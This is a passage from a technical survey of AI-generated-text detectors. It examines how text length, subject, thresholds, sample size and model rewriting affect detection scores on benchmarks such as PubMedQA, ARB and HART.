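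This fits better with the idea that the scoring model has memorised some of the human abstracts. The differences are small for a sample of 150 texts per class, and DetectGPT doesn't show the same order. But Fast-DetectGPT's order was the same in two further tests on deliberately altered ChatGPT answers.

Mitchell and colleagues offered a third explanation, specific to DetectGPT. The method relies on T5 to make small, sensible changes to a passage, and T5 may be bad at rewording medical text. PubMedQA's short texts could make this worse, since changing 15% of a 58-word text means replacing only about four two-word spans.

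Poor rewording may well lower DetectGPT's score on biomedical answers, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between news and biomedical answers. DetectGPT's score was 0.10 lower on ChatGPT's biomedical answers than on its news. Fast-DetectGPT's score was 0.09 lower and the average log probability's was 0.08 lower, though neither method rewords anything. DetectGPT also did better on GPT-4's biomedical answers than on GPT-4's news or stories.

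Methods based on probability often detect machine-written stories easily. For the five open base models, average log probability scored 0.95 on stories, 0.83 on news and 0.82 on Wikipedia paragraphs. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with reports that machine-written fiction is noticeably generic.

Generic fiction doesn't seem to help every detector. RoBERTa-large scored 0.38 on GPT-4's stories, which is worse than chance. The advantage of the probability-based methods could also come from the human stories, whose rare words and misspellings may make them less predictable than BBC articles. To test the two explanations, one could compare the average log probability of stories and news, separately for machine and human texts. If the machine texts scored alike and the human stories scored much lower than the human news, the advantage would come from the human writing.

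### Separating subject from length and prompt

None of these explanations deals with the main difficulty in interpreting PubMedQA, which is that it differs from the other two sets in several ways at once. Its subject is medicine, its texts are about a third as long, and its generator answers a question instead of continuing an opening. If the three effects simply add up, the gap between PubMedQA and XSum is

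$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{subject}} + \Delta_{\text{length}} + \Delta_{\text{prompt}}$$

The benchmark supplies only the total. An effect of −0.09 from length and none from subject would give the same result as the reverse.

A rough calculation suggests that length could be enough by itself. Suppose that a detector averages evidence over independent tokens and that its scores for human and machine texts form two bell curves of equal width. The gap between the curves, measured in standard deviations, then grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If the AUROC is known for texts of *n* tokens, the AUROC for texts of *m* tokens is

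$$\text{AUROC}(m) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\;\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{AUROC}(n)\big)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Fast-DetectGPT's 0.991 on ChatGPT's news corresponds to 2.35 on the normal scale. For texts a third as long, this falls to 1.36, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.91. The observed score on PubMedQA was 0.90.

The close match is partly luck. The same calculation for GPT-4 predicts 0.78, but the observed score was 0.85. The formula probably exaggerates the effect of length, because tokens are not independent and some differences between texts, such as an unusual topic, don't average out as a text gets longer. But it shows that text length could explain a drop from 0.99 to 0.90 without any effect specific to medicine.

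Bao and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting passages from WritingPrompts to a range of lengths. On ChatGPT's stories, the detectors generally did better with longer passages. On GPT-4's stories, Fast-DetectGPT still improved steadily with length, but DetectGPT got worse beyond about 90 words, and the supervised detectors got worse as the passages grew.

Bao and colleagues suspect that these detectors treat a passage as one long chain of tokens, and that this approach doesn't carry over well to other lengths. The explanation for RoBERTa-large may be simpler. Its score of 0.38 means that its evidence tended to favor the wrong answer, and a longer text makes misleading evidence more consistent too.

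Mitchell and colleagues divided the pairs into three equal groups by length, without cutting any texts, and calculated DetectGPT's AUROC within each group. The effect of length varied with the dataset and the generator, and in some cases the longest texts were harder to classify. They think T5 may fill gaps less reliably when it has to fill more than 20 at once, in which case filling a few at a time could help. Comparing different texts gives weaker evidence about length than cutting the same texts does, because long stories may differ from short ones in other ways.

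Chen and Khisti tested the effect of text length with their own detector, SurpMark. It sorts the tokens of a text into a few levels of surprise and counts how often each level follows each other level. It then checks whether these counts are closer to those of known human texts or known machine texts. For example, it can detect that language models tend to follow a very surprising token with a very predictable one.

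SurpMark's AUROC rose quickly as texts grew from 50 tokens to about 150 to 200, and more slowly after that. On stories by the open model Gemma 7B, all seven detectors in the comparison improved with length, and SurpMark ranked first only above 150 tokens. Length can therefore affect the ranking as well as the scores. PubMedQA's texts average roughly 80 tokens, within the range where extra length helps most.

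A crossed design could separate the three effects. It would include every combination of subject (news, medicine or fiction), length (50 or 150 words) and prompt (a question or an opening), which makes twelve groups of texts. One generator would write all the machine texts with the same sampling settings, and one model would score them.

Most of the material for this already exists. Full biomedical abstracts are long enough for the 150-word groups, and a Reddit premise can serve as the question for a story. Someone would have to write questions for the news articles, such as "What happened on the beach in Caparica?" The short texts should be cut from the long ones, because asking a model for 50 words may change how it writes. The score should also exclude the prompt, because a long question would make up a larger share of a short text.

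The effect of length would then be the average difference between the long and short versions over the six combinations of subject and prompt. The effects of subject and prompt could be calculated the same way. The design would also show whether the effects interact, for example whether shortening texts hurts detection more in medicine than in fiction. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can hardly improve, so it would be better to compare scores on the normal scale used above than to compare AUROCs directly.

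A much easier first step would be to truncate the existing XSum and WritingPrompts pairs to the length of the PubMedQA pairs and score them again. If Fast-DetectGPT's score on ChatGPT's news and stories fell to about 0.90, length would explain most of the difference between the datasets, and subject and prompt would explain little.

### Results with newer generators

Later papers have run Fast-DetectGPT on the same three sources with other generators. The first two rows of the table come from *AGENT-X* (2025), which introduces a detector made up of several cooperating language-model agents.

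| Generator | Reported by | News | Stories | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | *AGENT-X* | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | *AGENT-X* | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3 | Ebrahimi and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT, tested again | Ebrahimi and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, tested again | Ebrahimi and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Five newer models | Wang and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

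Fast-DetectGPT does worst on biomedical answers in every row, even where its scores on all three sets are poor. Other detectors show this pattern less consistently. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests, the biomedical set, PubMedQA, was the hardest for ten of twelve detectors on ChatGPT's text, six on GPT-4's and nine on Claude 3's. The most extreme case was RADAR, a supervised detector, which scored 0.995 on Claude 3's news and 0.52 on its biomedical answers.

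The scoring model also affects which set is hardest. *AGENT-X* lists Fast-DetectGPT's results on ChatGPT's text with the small model Phi-2 doing the scoring. The scores are 0.81 for both news and biomedical answers and 0.72 for stories, so stories are the hardest set with Phi-2.

Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated the 2023 tests of Fast-DetectGPT on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their scores match the earlier ones almost exactly on news and stories, but are lower on biomedical answers, at 0.78 instead of 0.90 for ChatGPT and 0.69 instead of 0.85 for GPT-4. The researchers don't explain the difference.

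The RoBERTa detectors always give the same text the same score. On ChatGPT's news and stories, RoBERTa-base scored 0.92 and 0.71, as in 2023, but on the biomedical answers it scored 0.45, compared with 0.62 in 2023. The two teams therefore almost certainly gave the detectors different biomedical texts, or prepared the same ones differently. For instance, one team may have left the question in and the other taken it out.

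This is enough to change which detector ranks first. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' results for GPT-4, RADAR averages 0.89 over the three sets and Fast-DetectGPT averages 0.85. On news and stories alone, Fast-DetectGPT is slightly ahead, at 0.933 to 0.926. It would also rank first overall if its 2023 PubMedQA score were used.

Some tests with newer models do not include PubMedQA. Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran Fast-DetectGPT on text by GPT-4o, where it scored 0.92 on news and 0.99 on stories, and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it scored 0.99 on news and 0.98 on stories. Chen and Khisti found much lower scores. Averaged over news, stories and Wikipedia paragraphs, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.72 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.68 on GPT-4.1 mini and 0.43 on the chat version of GPT-5. The average log probability and Binoculars both scored about 0.50 on GPT-5's text.

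The test included no medical writing, so that can't be the cause of these low scores. The scoring model may be part of the cause. Chen and Khisti used GPT-2 Large, which dates from 2019, and most of the older methods improved with a stronger scoring model, especially on GPT-5's stories.

SurpMark scored 0.81 on the same GPT-5 text, but unlike the zero-shot detectors, it used 300 labeled human texts and 300 labeled machine texts for each dataset and generator. Its score shows that GPT-5's writing still differs measurably from human writing, though SurpMark might not do as well on text from a model it had no examples of.

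Stories are not reliably easy for Fast-DetectGPT either. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, tested it on the part of the MAGE benchmark that takes its human texts from WritingPrompts and its machine texts from many generators. It scored 0.76, far below its 0.99 on ChatGPT's stories. DetectLLM, a method that combines the probability of each token with its rank among the model's predictions, scored 0.91. On ChatGPT's stories in 2023, the same kind of method had scored 0.90, well below Fast-DetectGPT.

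## Metrics, thresholds and sample size

AUROC is an average over every threshold a detector could use. Each threshold has its own FPR and recall, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. AUROC is the area under it:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 R(t)\,dt$$

where *R*(*t*) is the recall at an FPR of *t*. FPRs above 5% make up 95% of this average, although few teachers or editors could accept them. This is how a high AUROC can go with poor recall at low FPRs.

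### Equal AUROC, different recall

Two hypothetical detectors have the same AUROC but fail on different texts. Detector A scores 80% of machine texts above every human text but can't distinguish the other 20% from human writing. Detector B scores 80% of human texts below every machine text but can't distinguish the other 20% from machine writing, perhaps because the writers use a plain, predictable style. If each human text is paired with each machine text, either detector orders 80% of the pairs correctly and, on average, half of the other 20% by chance, so both AUROCs are 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

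At an FPR of 1%, Detector A still catches the 80% of machine texts that stand out. Detector B gives a fifth of all human texts the same scores as machine texts. To keep the FPR at 1%, it can flag only one in 20 of those human texts, so it also catches only one in 20 machine texts.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 80% | 5% |
| Recall at 20% FPR | 84% | 100% |
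| Average recall from 0% to 5% FPR | 80.5% | 12.5% |
| Weighted AUROC | 0.81 | 0.34 |

Detector B would suit someone who only wants a shortlist for closer reading and can tolerate many false alarms, but it is nearly useless as a basis for accusations.

Researchers have proposed the metrics in the last two rows to reveal such differences. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports a partial AUROC, which averages recall over FPRs from 0% to 5%. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) uses the whole curve but halves the weight with every five-percentage-point increase in FPR. *ARB* (2026) uses a simpler main metric, recall at 1% FPR.

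A detector can have a higher AUROC on one benchmark than on another and still catch fewer machine texts there at a low false positive rate (FPR). *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Binoculars on two benchmarks, GEN and DetectRL-X. Its AUROC was 0.46 on GEN and 0.68 on DetectRL-X. At 5% FPR, however, it caught 24% of the machine texts on GEN and only 9% on DetectRL-X. GEN's machine texts come from eight generators, and several detectors ranked some generators' output above human writing and others' below it. This would explain how a detector can do worse than chance on average and still catch a fair number of texts.

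### What 150 pairs can show

Each AUROC that Bao and colleagues published for ChatGPT and GPT-4 rests on 150 human and 150 machine texts. Another 150 pairs would have given a somewhat different figure. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, estimates the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_M-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_H-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_M\,n_H}}$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

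Here *A* is the AUROC, and *n_M* and *n_H* are the numbers of machine and human texts. *Q*₁ approximates the chance that two random machine texts both outscore the same human text, and *Q*₂ the chance that one machine text outscores two random human texts. The formula includes *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ because the 22,500 possible pairs are not independent, since one odd text affects 150 of them.

With 150 texts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.86 to 0.94. At 0.99 the standard error is about 0.006.

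On ChatGPT's news articles, GPTZero had an AUROC of 0.995 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.991. This difference of 0.004 doesn't establish which detector is better on news, because its standard error would be about 0.007 if the two results were independent. A single human article that outscored all 150 machine articles would lower a detector's AUROC by 1/150, or about 0.0067, which is also more than the difference. On GPT-4's stories, Fast-DetectGPT's lead of 0.96 to 0.83 is about five standard errors, so 150 texts are plenty to establish it.

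The formula treats all the texts as unrelated. In fact both detectors scored the same texts, and each machine text shares a subject and an opening with its human partner. A better method is to resample whole pairs:

1. Draw 150 pairs at random from the original 150, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both detectors' AUROCs on this draw and note the difference.
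3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

This may give a narrower interval, because a text that is hard for both detectors no longer counts as a difference between them. But GPTZero's lead on news would be statistically significant only if the sampling errors in the two AUROCs had a correlation of at least about 0.94, which seems unlikely for two detectors that work so differently.

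Tang and colleagues used a similar procedure with 2,000 texts per class. They drew human and machine texts separately but used the same draws for every detector. On one benchmark, HART, average log probability had an AUROC of 0.76 (interval 0.74 to 0.77) and a recall of 15% at 5% FPR (interval 8% to 24%). Recall at a low FPR can therefore be very uncertain even in a sample 13 times as large as the one for ChatGPT, because it depends on the exact scores of a few high-scoring human texts.

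### How few texts set the threshold

With 150 human texts, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate (FPR) depends on the one or two texts with the highest scores. Flagging one text gives a measured FPR of 0.67%, and flagging two gives 1.33%. If a detector flags one of the 150, the 95% confidence interval for its true FPR runs from about 0.02% to 3.7%.

Fast-DetectGPT's recall of 87% at 1% FPR on ChatGPT's stories depends on a threshold of this kind. At the same threshold, its FPR on new Reddit stories could be well under 1% or more than 3%. Even if the threshold were exactly right, the recall would still be uncertain, because 87% of 150 machine texts gives an interval of roughly 80% to 92%. In their introduction, Bao and colleagues report 80% recall on ChatGPT's text at the same FPR, but they don't name a dataset.

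Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated how far a threshold meant for 1% FPR can miss its target. In the middle 95% of their trials, the true FPR ranged as follows:

| Human texts used to set the threshold | Range of the true FPR |
|---|---|
| 50 | No valid threshold |
| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% |

Their method compares each new text with a reference sample of *m* human texts. If *k* of these score at least as high as the new text, it receives the value

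$$p = \frac{1+k}{m+1}$$

and the detector flags it when *p* is 1% or less. On average over possible reference samples, this flags at most 1% of human texts of the same kind. With 50 reference texts, the lowest possible *p* is 1/51, or about 2%, so the detector can never flag anything. At least 99 are necessary. With 150, a new text must outscore every human text in the sample, and a single human text therefore sets the threshold.

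Confirming a very low error rate requires a far larger sample. If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true FPR is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the FPR of the company's detector on academic essays as 0.004%, or one in 25,000. To confirm a rate that low, an outside tester would need about 75,000 human essays with no flags.

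The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, which suggests a false positive rate below about 0.6%. But the passages come from only 99 authors, five each. If a detector tends to misjudge particular authors, the sample is closer to 99 independent texts, and the upper limit rises to about 3%.

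### When machine text is rare

Benchmarks usually contain as many machine texts as human ones, while a school or a newspaper may receive far fewer. Recall and FPR don't depend on the mix, but the share of flags that are correct does. If a fraction *π* of texts is machine-written, that share is

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where *R* is recall and *F* is the FPR. Take 1,000 texts, of which 50 are machine-written. With a recall of 87% and an FPR of 1%, a detector catches about 44 machine texts and wrongly flags about 10 human ones. At an FPR of 3.7%, the upper end of the interval for one flag in 150, it wrongly flags about 35.

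| Share of texts that are machine-written | Correct flags at 1% FPR | Correct flags at 3.7% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 96% |
| 5% | 82% | 55% |
| 1% | 47% | 19% |

A benchmark with 150 human texts is too small to distinguish between the two right-hand columns. Where 5% of texts are machine-written, its results can't show whether about one flag in six is wrong or nearly one in two.

The number of people affected also depends on how many texts a detector checks. Pangram gives the example of a large university that receives 100,000 papers a year. If students had written all the papers themselves, a detector with the 0.51% FPR reported by Turnitin, a company that checks student work, would falsely flag about 500 of them. A detector with Pangram's stated rate would falsely flag four. Both rates come from the companies selling the detectors.

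### Moving a threshold to other texts

An AUROC for news compares news articles only with other news articles. Suppose a detector scored every story, human or machine, two points higher than it scored a comparable news article. Its AUROC on stories could still be 0.99, but a threshold set on news might flag many human stories as machine-written.

Janga and Zhan found a shift of this kind among texts of the same length. They set one threshold for average log probability on a mixture of Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, all cut to 50 tokens, and aimed for an overall FPR of 5%. The overall rate was close to the target, but the threshold flagged 13.2% of the human Wikipedia texts and 0.8% of the human news texts, a difference of about 16 times.

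Tang and colleagues set each detector's threshold for a 5% FPR on development texts from GEN, then applied the same threshold to GEN's test texts and two other benchmarks. Fast-DetectGPT's FPR was 3.9% on GEN's test texts and 3.7% on HART, but 24.9% on DetectRL-X. Binoculars' FPR reached 30.2%. Average log probability had an FPR between 3.9% and 6.0%, but it caught few machine texts on any of the three benchmarks, so a stable FPR alone doesn't show that a detector works well.

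Their own detector, CPD, did much better, with FPRs from 3.5% to 7.0% and recall from 70% to 92%. It measures how much a token's probability rises when the scoring model is given all the preceding text instead of just one token, and compares this with the rise expected under the model. Dividing the total score by the number of tokens gave an FPR of 11.9% on DetectRL-X, while dividing it by the square root of that number gave 6.5%.

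One reason is that an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. If human texts have the same mean score at every length, a threshold set on texts of *n*₀ tokens has the following FPR on texts of *n* tokens, according to Janga and Zhan:

$$\text{FPR}(n) = 1-\Phi\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is 2.33 for a target of 1%. By this formula, a threshold that flags 1% of 200-token news articles would flag about 7% of texts with 80 tokens, roughly the length of those in PubMedQA. Length alone could therefore make a news threshold unsafe for biomedical answers. This applies to scores that are averages over tokens. Fast-DetectGPT divides by a standard deviation that grows with length, so it should be less sensitive to this particular problem.

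However, the mean score for human texts sometimes changes with length. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% FPR at 200 tokens and applied them to 10-token texts. Binoculars, whose mean score for human texts hardly changed with length, flagged 29% of the human texts, while average log probability flagged only 1%. The first words of a text are hard to predict without context, so short texts get average log probabilities more typical of human writing. Some of the rise in Binoculars' false positive rate may also be due to subject matter, because news made up a third of the shorter texts but only 2.5% of those with 200 tokens.

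Commercial detectors come with a threshold already set. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai's default setting flagged 16 of 165 human fiction passages (10%), compared with two of 165 blog passages and one of 165 scientific ones. Testing it only on blogs would have given little indication of the higher false positive rate on fiction.

Resetting the threshold can help if the detector still ranks the new texts well. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a RoBERTa detector that had an AUROC of 0.995 on an unfamiliar kind of text but needed a new threshold because its scores had shifted. A new threshold would not have been enough for the disaster posts in CrisisFake. Zhou and Zhan set thresholds on posts about other disasters and left them unchanged for the test. Among 14 configurations without extra training on disaster posts, the best recall at a low FPR was 3.6%. The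 AUROCs of these configurations ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, so they could hardly rank the posts correctly.

### The evaluation by Jabarian and Imas

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set a maximum FPR, or "policy cap", based on the user's tolerance for false accusations. They adjust each detector's threshold to meet the cap, then compare how much machine text the detectors miss. This avoids comparing raw scores, since a score of 0.5 can mean different things for different products.

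Their corpus contains 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text from a prompt with a topic and a target length. The detectors were Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and OpenAI's older RoBERTa-base.

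Across the genres and generators, AUROC was at least 0.998 for Pangram, 0.984 for Originality.ai and 0.960 for GPTZero. RoBERTa-base's ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. The commercial products differed far more clearly under the policy caps than in AUROC. The table gives the share of machine texts each detector missed, from the easiest generator to the hardest.

| Detector | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
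|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.0% to 2.1% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 7% to 51% | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 100% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

GPTZero catches nearly everything at a cap of 1% and nothing at 0.5%. The reason seems to be that almost all its scores were 0 or 1. It flagged 0.71% of human texts, about 14 of them, whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. Enough of these must have had the maximum score that no threshold could bring the rate below 0.5% without rejecting every machine text too. With scores of only 0 and 1, AUROC is simply

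$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + R - F}{2}$$

On Gemini's Amazon reviews, GPTZero's average scores for machine and human texts differed by 0.925. From that difference, the formula gives 0.9625, exactly the AUROC reported in the paper. This AUROC therefore describes the detector at only one threshold, although the metric is meant to cover all thresholds. Jabarian and Imas used only one field of GPTZero's output, and a more finely graded score, if the product offered one, might have met the lower cap.

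The corpus is too small to test the strictest FPR cap, because 0.01% of 1,992 texts is a fifth of one text. Pangram and Originality.ai each flagged one text at this cap, an FPR of 0.05%, which is five times the permitted rate. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same texts they used to score the detectors, which gives every detector a best-case result. Setting the thresholds on half the corpus and testing on the other half would be closer to real use.

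Jabarian and Imas's own results suggest that one threshold may not suit every genre. For each genre, they found the threshold with the largest gap between recall and FPR. For Originality.ai, it was 0.43 on news and 0.003 on novels. On novels by Claude Opus 4, the detector's AUROC was 0.9999, which means it ranked the texts almost perfectly. It missed only 0.2% of Claude Opus 4's texts with the threshold for novels, but 37% with a threshold of 0.5 for all genres.

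Some of the texts may also have been too easy to classify. By a standard readability formula, the human novels required 45 years of schooling on average, and the machine-written ones eight to ten. Jabarian and Imas attribute the high figure to the lack of full stops in some of the old novels. Novels make up half the corpus, so missing punctuation could account for part of the detectors' success. In one of the paper's printed examples, the machine text is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke.

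Error rates for small groups of texts are imprecise. On news passages under 50 words, GPTZero missed 44% of Claude Opus 4's texts, but the published rates imply that there were only nine such texts. Four misses in nine are compatible with a true miss rate from 14% to 79%. A test of StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites machine text to avoid detection, gives stronger evidence because it used the full corpus. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of the rewritten texts, depending on the genre and generator, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

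Two University of Chicago centres and the Google Cloud Research Program supported Jabarian's work, and Jabarian and Imas both declared no conflicts of interest. Google makes one of the four generators, and Imas was director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind by June 2026, according to *Google DeepMind Economist Warns of an AI ‘Cascade Effect’ on Jobs* (2026). Neither connection is an obvious reason to favour one detector over another.

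GPTZero, which has an interest in the ranking, reran the test with a version of its detector from December 2025, months after the paper came out. It reported that its detector missed 52 machine texts, while Pangram missed 85. The difference is probably too large to be chance, although the company could have improved its detector with this corpus in mind. Each detector wrongly flagged one of the 1,992 human texts. That result is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from almost zero to 0.28%, so the rerun can't show which detector wrongly flags fewer human texts.

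## When a model rewrites, summarises or edits human text

Asking whether a human or a machine wrote a text combines the questions of where its content came from and who chose its wording. The answers can differ, for example when a journalist writes a report and asks a chatbot to smooth the prose, or when a student puts a chatbot's essay into their own words.

| | A person chose the wording | A model chose the wording |
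|---|---|---|
| Content from a person | Ordinary human writing | Model-rewritten human text |
| Content from a model | Machine draft that a person reworded | Direct generation |

Benchmarks based on direct generation compare only the top left and bottom right cells, where the two answers agree, so a high score can't show whether a detector responds to content, wording or both.

For detectors that use token probabilities, the answer is probably both. Suppose that every text *x* expresses exactly one content *c*. The log probability of the text then splits into two parts:

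$$\log p(x) = \log p(c) + \log p(x \mid c)$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the total probability that the scoring model gives to all texts with that content. The first part measures how predictable the content is, and the second measures how predictable the wording is, given the content. When a model generates a text directly, it supplies both the content and the wording, so both parts tend to be high. A model that rewrites a BBC report makes the wording more predictable but keeps the names, numbers and events from the original. The rewritten report should therefore score between the original and a directly generated report. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars adjust the log probability in their own ways, so this is only a rough guide to their scores.

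### The same text in four versions

*ARB*, a 2026 benchmark by Perrone and Romano, tests this directly. It takes 600 human texts each from XSum, WritingPrompts and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. All are between 150 and 500 words long. Four open models with three to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, each produced three versions of every text:

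- Direct generation: the model writes about a topic without seeing the human text. The topic is XSum's one-sentence summary, the Reddit premise or the web page's opening sentences.
- Rewritten human text: the model receives the whole human text, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts but change the wording and sentence structure where possible.
- Rewritten machine text: the model receives its own direct generation, with almost the same instructions.

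With the originals, this makes 23,400 texts. The table shows the share that each detector caught at a threshold that flags 1% of the human originals, a limit that reflects the harm done by false accusations.

| Detector | Direct generation | Rewritten human text | Rewritten machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 78.3% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 15.1% | 83.0% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 12.2% | 64.6% |
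| RoBERTa-Defense | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| BERT-Defense | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The last two are older supervised detectors that caught almost nothing. The other three caught most of the rewritten machine texts but few of the rewritten human ones, even though the same models rewrote both, so rewriting alone can't explain the low recall on rewritten human texts. Length can't explain it either, because the rewritten machine texts were the shortest, averaging 210 words, against 227 for the rewritten human texts and 237 for the direct generations.

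AUROC fell less than recall did. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.990 on direct generations and 0.874 on rewritten human texts, so it usually gave a rewritten text a higher score than a human original, but seldom one high enough to cross the threshold. This is consistent with rewritten texts scoring between human originals and direct generations. Binoculars fell further, from 0.983 to 0.666. BERT-Defense did worse than chance, but reversing its scores produces the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.79 for direct generations, 0.55 for rewritten human texts and 0.77 for rewritten machine texts.

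Binoculars and RADAR lost especially large amounts of recall on rewritten texts from XSum and OpenWebText, while the drop on WritingPrompts was smaller for some detectors. This may be because rewriting removes the misspellings and odd word choices in WritingPrompts' Reddit stories, making them much more predictable, whereas XSum's BBC prose is already polished. Differences between generators were less consistent. Qwen's texts were harder for some detectors and Llama's were often easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, but no generator was the easiest for every detector.

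### How much the rewriting changed

The models changed the human texts more than their own. Perrone and Romano measured this with a normalised edit distance, roughly the share of tokens that must change to turn one version into the other. It averaged 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for machine texts. Rewriting also shortened the human texts more, to 80% of their original length, compared with 89% for machine texts. Perrone and Romano therefore do not claim that the origin of the content alone causes the gap in recall.

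However, the models rewrote ARB's human texts more heavily than their own, which may well have made the gap smaller. Heavier rewriting leaves less of the person's wording and should make a text easier to detect, so with lighter rewriting the detectors might have caught even fewer of the human texts. Tang and colleagues provide some evidence for this effect from 936 human drafts that models had edited to different degrees. Their detector, CPD, separated the unedited drafts from direct generations with an AUROC of 0.935. The AUROC fell to 0.777 for the most heavily edited versions, with an edit ratio of 60% to 80%, because they scored more like machine text.

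How much a model changes a text also depends partly on whether a human or a model wrote it. A model replaces less in its own text, which already contains the sort of wording it tends to produce. RAIDAR, a detector that Perrone and Romano cite, uses this difference by having a model rewrite a text and treating a small number of changes as a sign of machine authorship. A follow-up to ARB could ask for several strengths of rewriting and compare human and machine texts that had changed by the same amount.

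ARB covers only English, fairly small open models and a single rewriting instruction, and it includes no commercial detectors. It also doesn't test texts that people have revised in several rounds, edited by hand or mixed with paragraphs of their own, though people often work in these ways. Some of the generated texts are faulty, including refusals and very short outputs, but these make up only 0.67% of the total, too few to matter much.

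### A failure or a correct answer

Whether Binoculars' 15.1% is a poor result depends on what its user wants to know. A teacher who forbids all AI help wants to know who chose the words, so for the teacher Binoculars missed about 85% of the cases. A journal that lets researchers polish their prose with AI but rejects invented papers wants to know where the content came from, so it would count the same 85% as correct answers.

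But if human text that a model has reworded still counts as human, the 15.1% of these texts that are flagged are false positives. For Fast-DetectGPT, the figure is 30.8%. Both rates are for a threshold set to flag 1% of the human originals. Neither detector therefore works well under either definition.

Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, built these competing definitions into the HART benchmark. It contains equal numbers of all four kinds of text, based on student essays, introductions to scientific papers, WritingPrompts stories and news. The same texts serve for three tasks:

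| What counts as "machine" | Label of a human draft that a model polished | Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI | Machine | 0.778 |
| AI content, whoever chose the wording | Human | 0.711 |
| Direct generation only | Human | 0.862 |

Fast-DetectGPT did worst at recognising AI content. The team improved on this by having a language model restate each text in simple words, which removes much of the original style. They scored the restatement as a measure of content and combined that score with the original text's score, which raised the AUROC for AI content from 0.711 to 0.855.

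Tang and colleagues used HART to check which definition a detector's scores fit better. They kept the passages and scores the same and changed only the labels.

| Detector | AUROC, labels by who wrote the draft | AUROC, labels by final wording |
|---|---|---|
| CPD | 0.892 | 0.655 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.704 | 0.760 |
| Binoculars | 0.706 | 0.768 |

CPD's scores mostly track whether a human or a model wrote the draft. The scores of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars track the source of the final wording slightly better than the source of the draft, so it is hard to defend their misses in ARB by arguing that they detected human content.

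This seems to conflict with ARB, where origin made a large difference to the same two detectors. The likely explanation is that ARB's rewritten machine texts still had a model's ordinary wording, while in HART a model, a tool or a person had reworded the machine drafts to sound human. HART therefore compares predictable content in less predictable wording with less predictable content in more predictable wording, and the effects of content and wording can cancel out. When Tang and colleagues compared only these two groups, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both scored about 0.45, slightly worse than chance, and CPD scored 0.77.

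Developers can also choose a definition of AI-generated text and build a detector around it. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector that sorts scientific writing into human, AI-polished and AI-generated text. Its public demo groups polished text with human text and labels only AI-generated text as AI. On a set of peer reviews, the detectors in the paper classified 90% to 100% of the model-written reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of the human reviews that a model had polished.

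*Style as a Confound* (2026) compared human-written academic manuscripts with versions that professional editors had revised, and found that the editing could change detectors' output even though no model was involved. A change in score after editing therefore doesn't by itself show that a model did the editing.

### Summaries, translations and paraphrases

A model that summarises a human-written article chooses which facts to keep, but the content is still mostly human. *HC3 Plus* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on such texts. It added about 210,000 samples in English and Chinese to the questions and answers in HC3.

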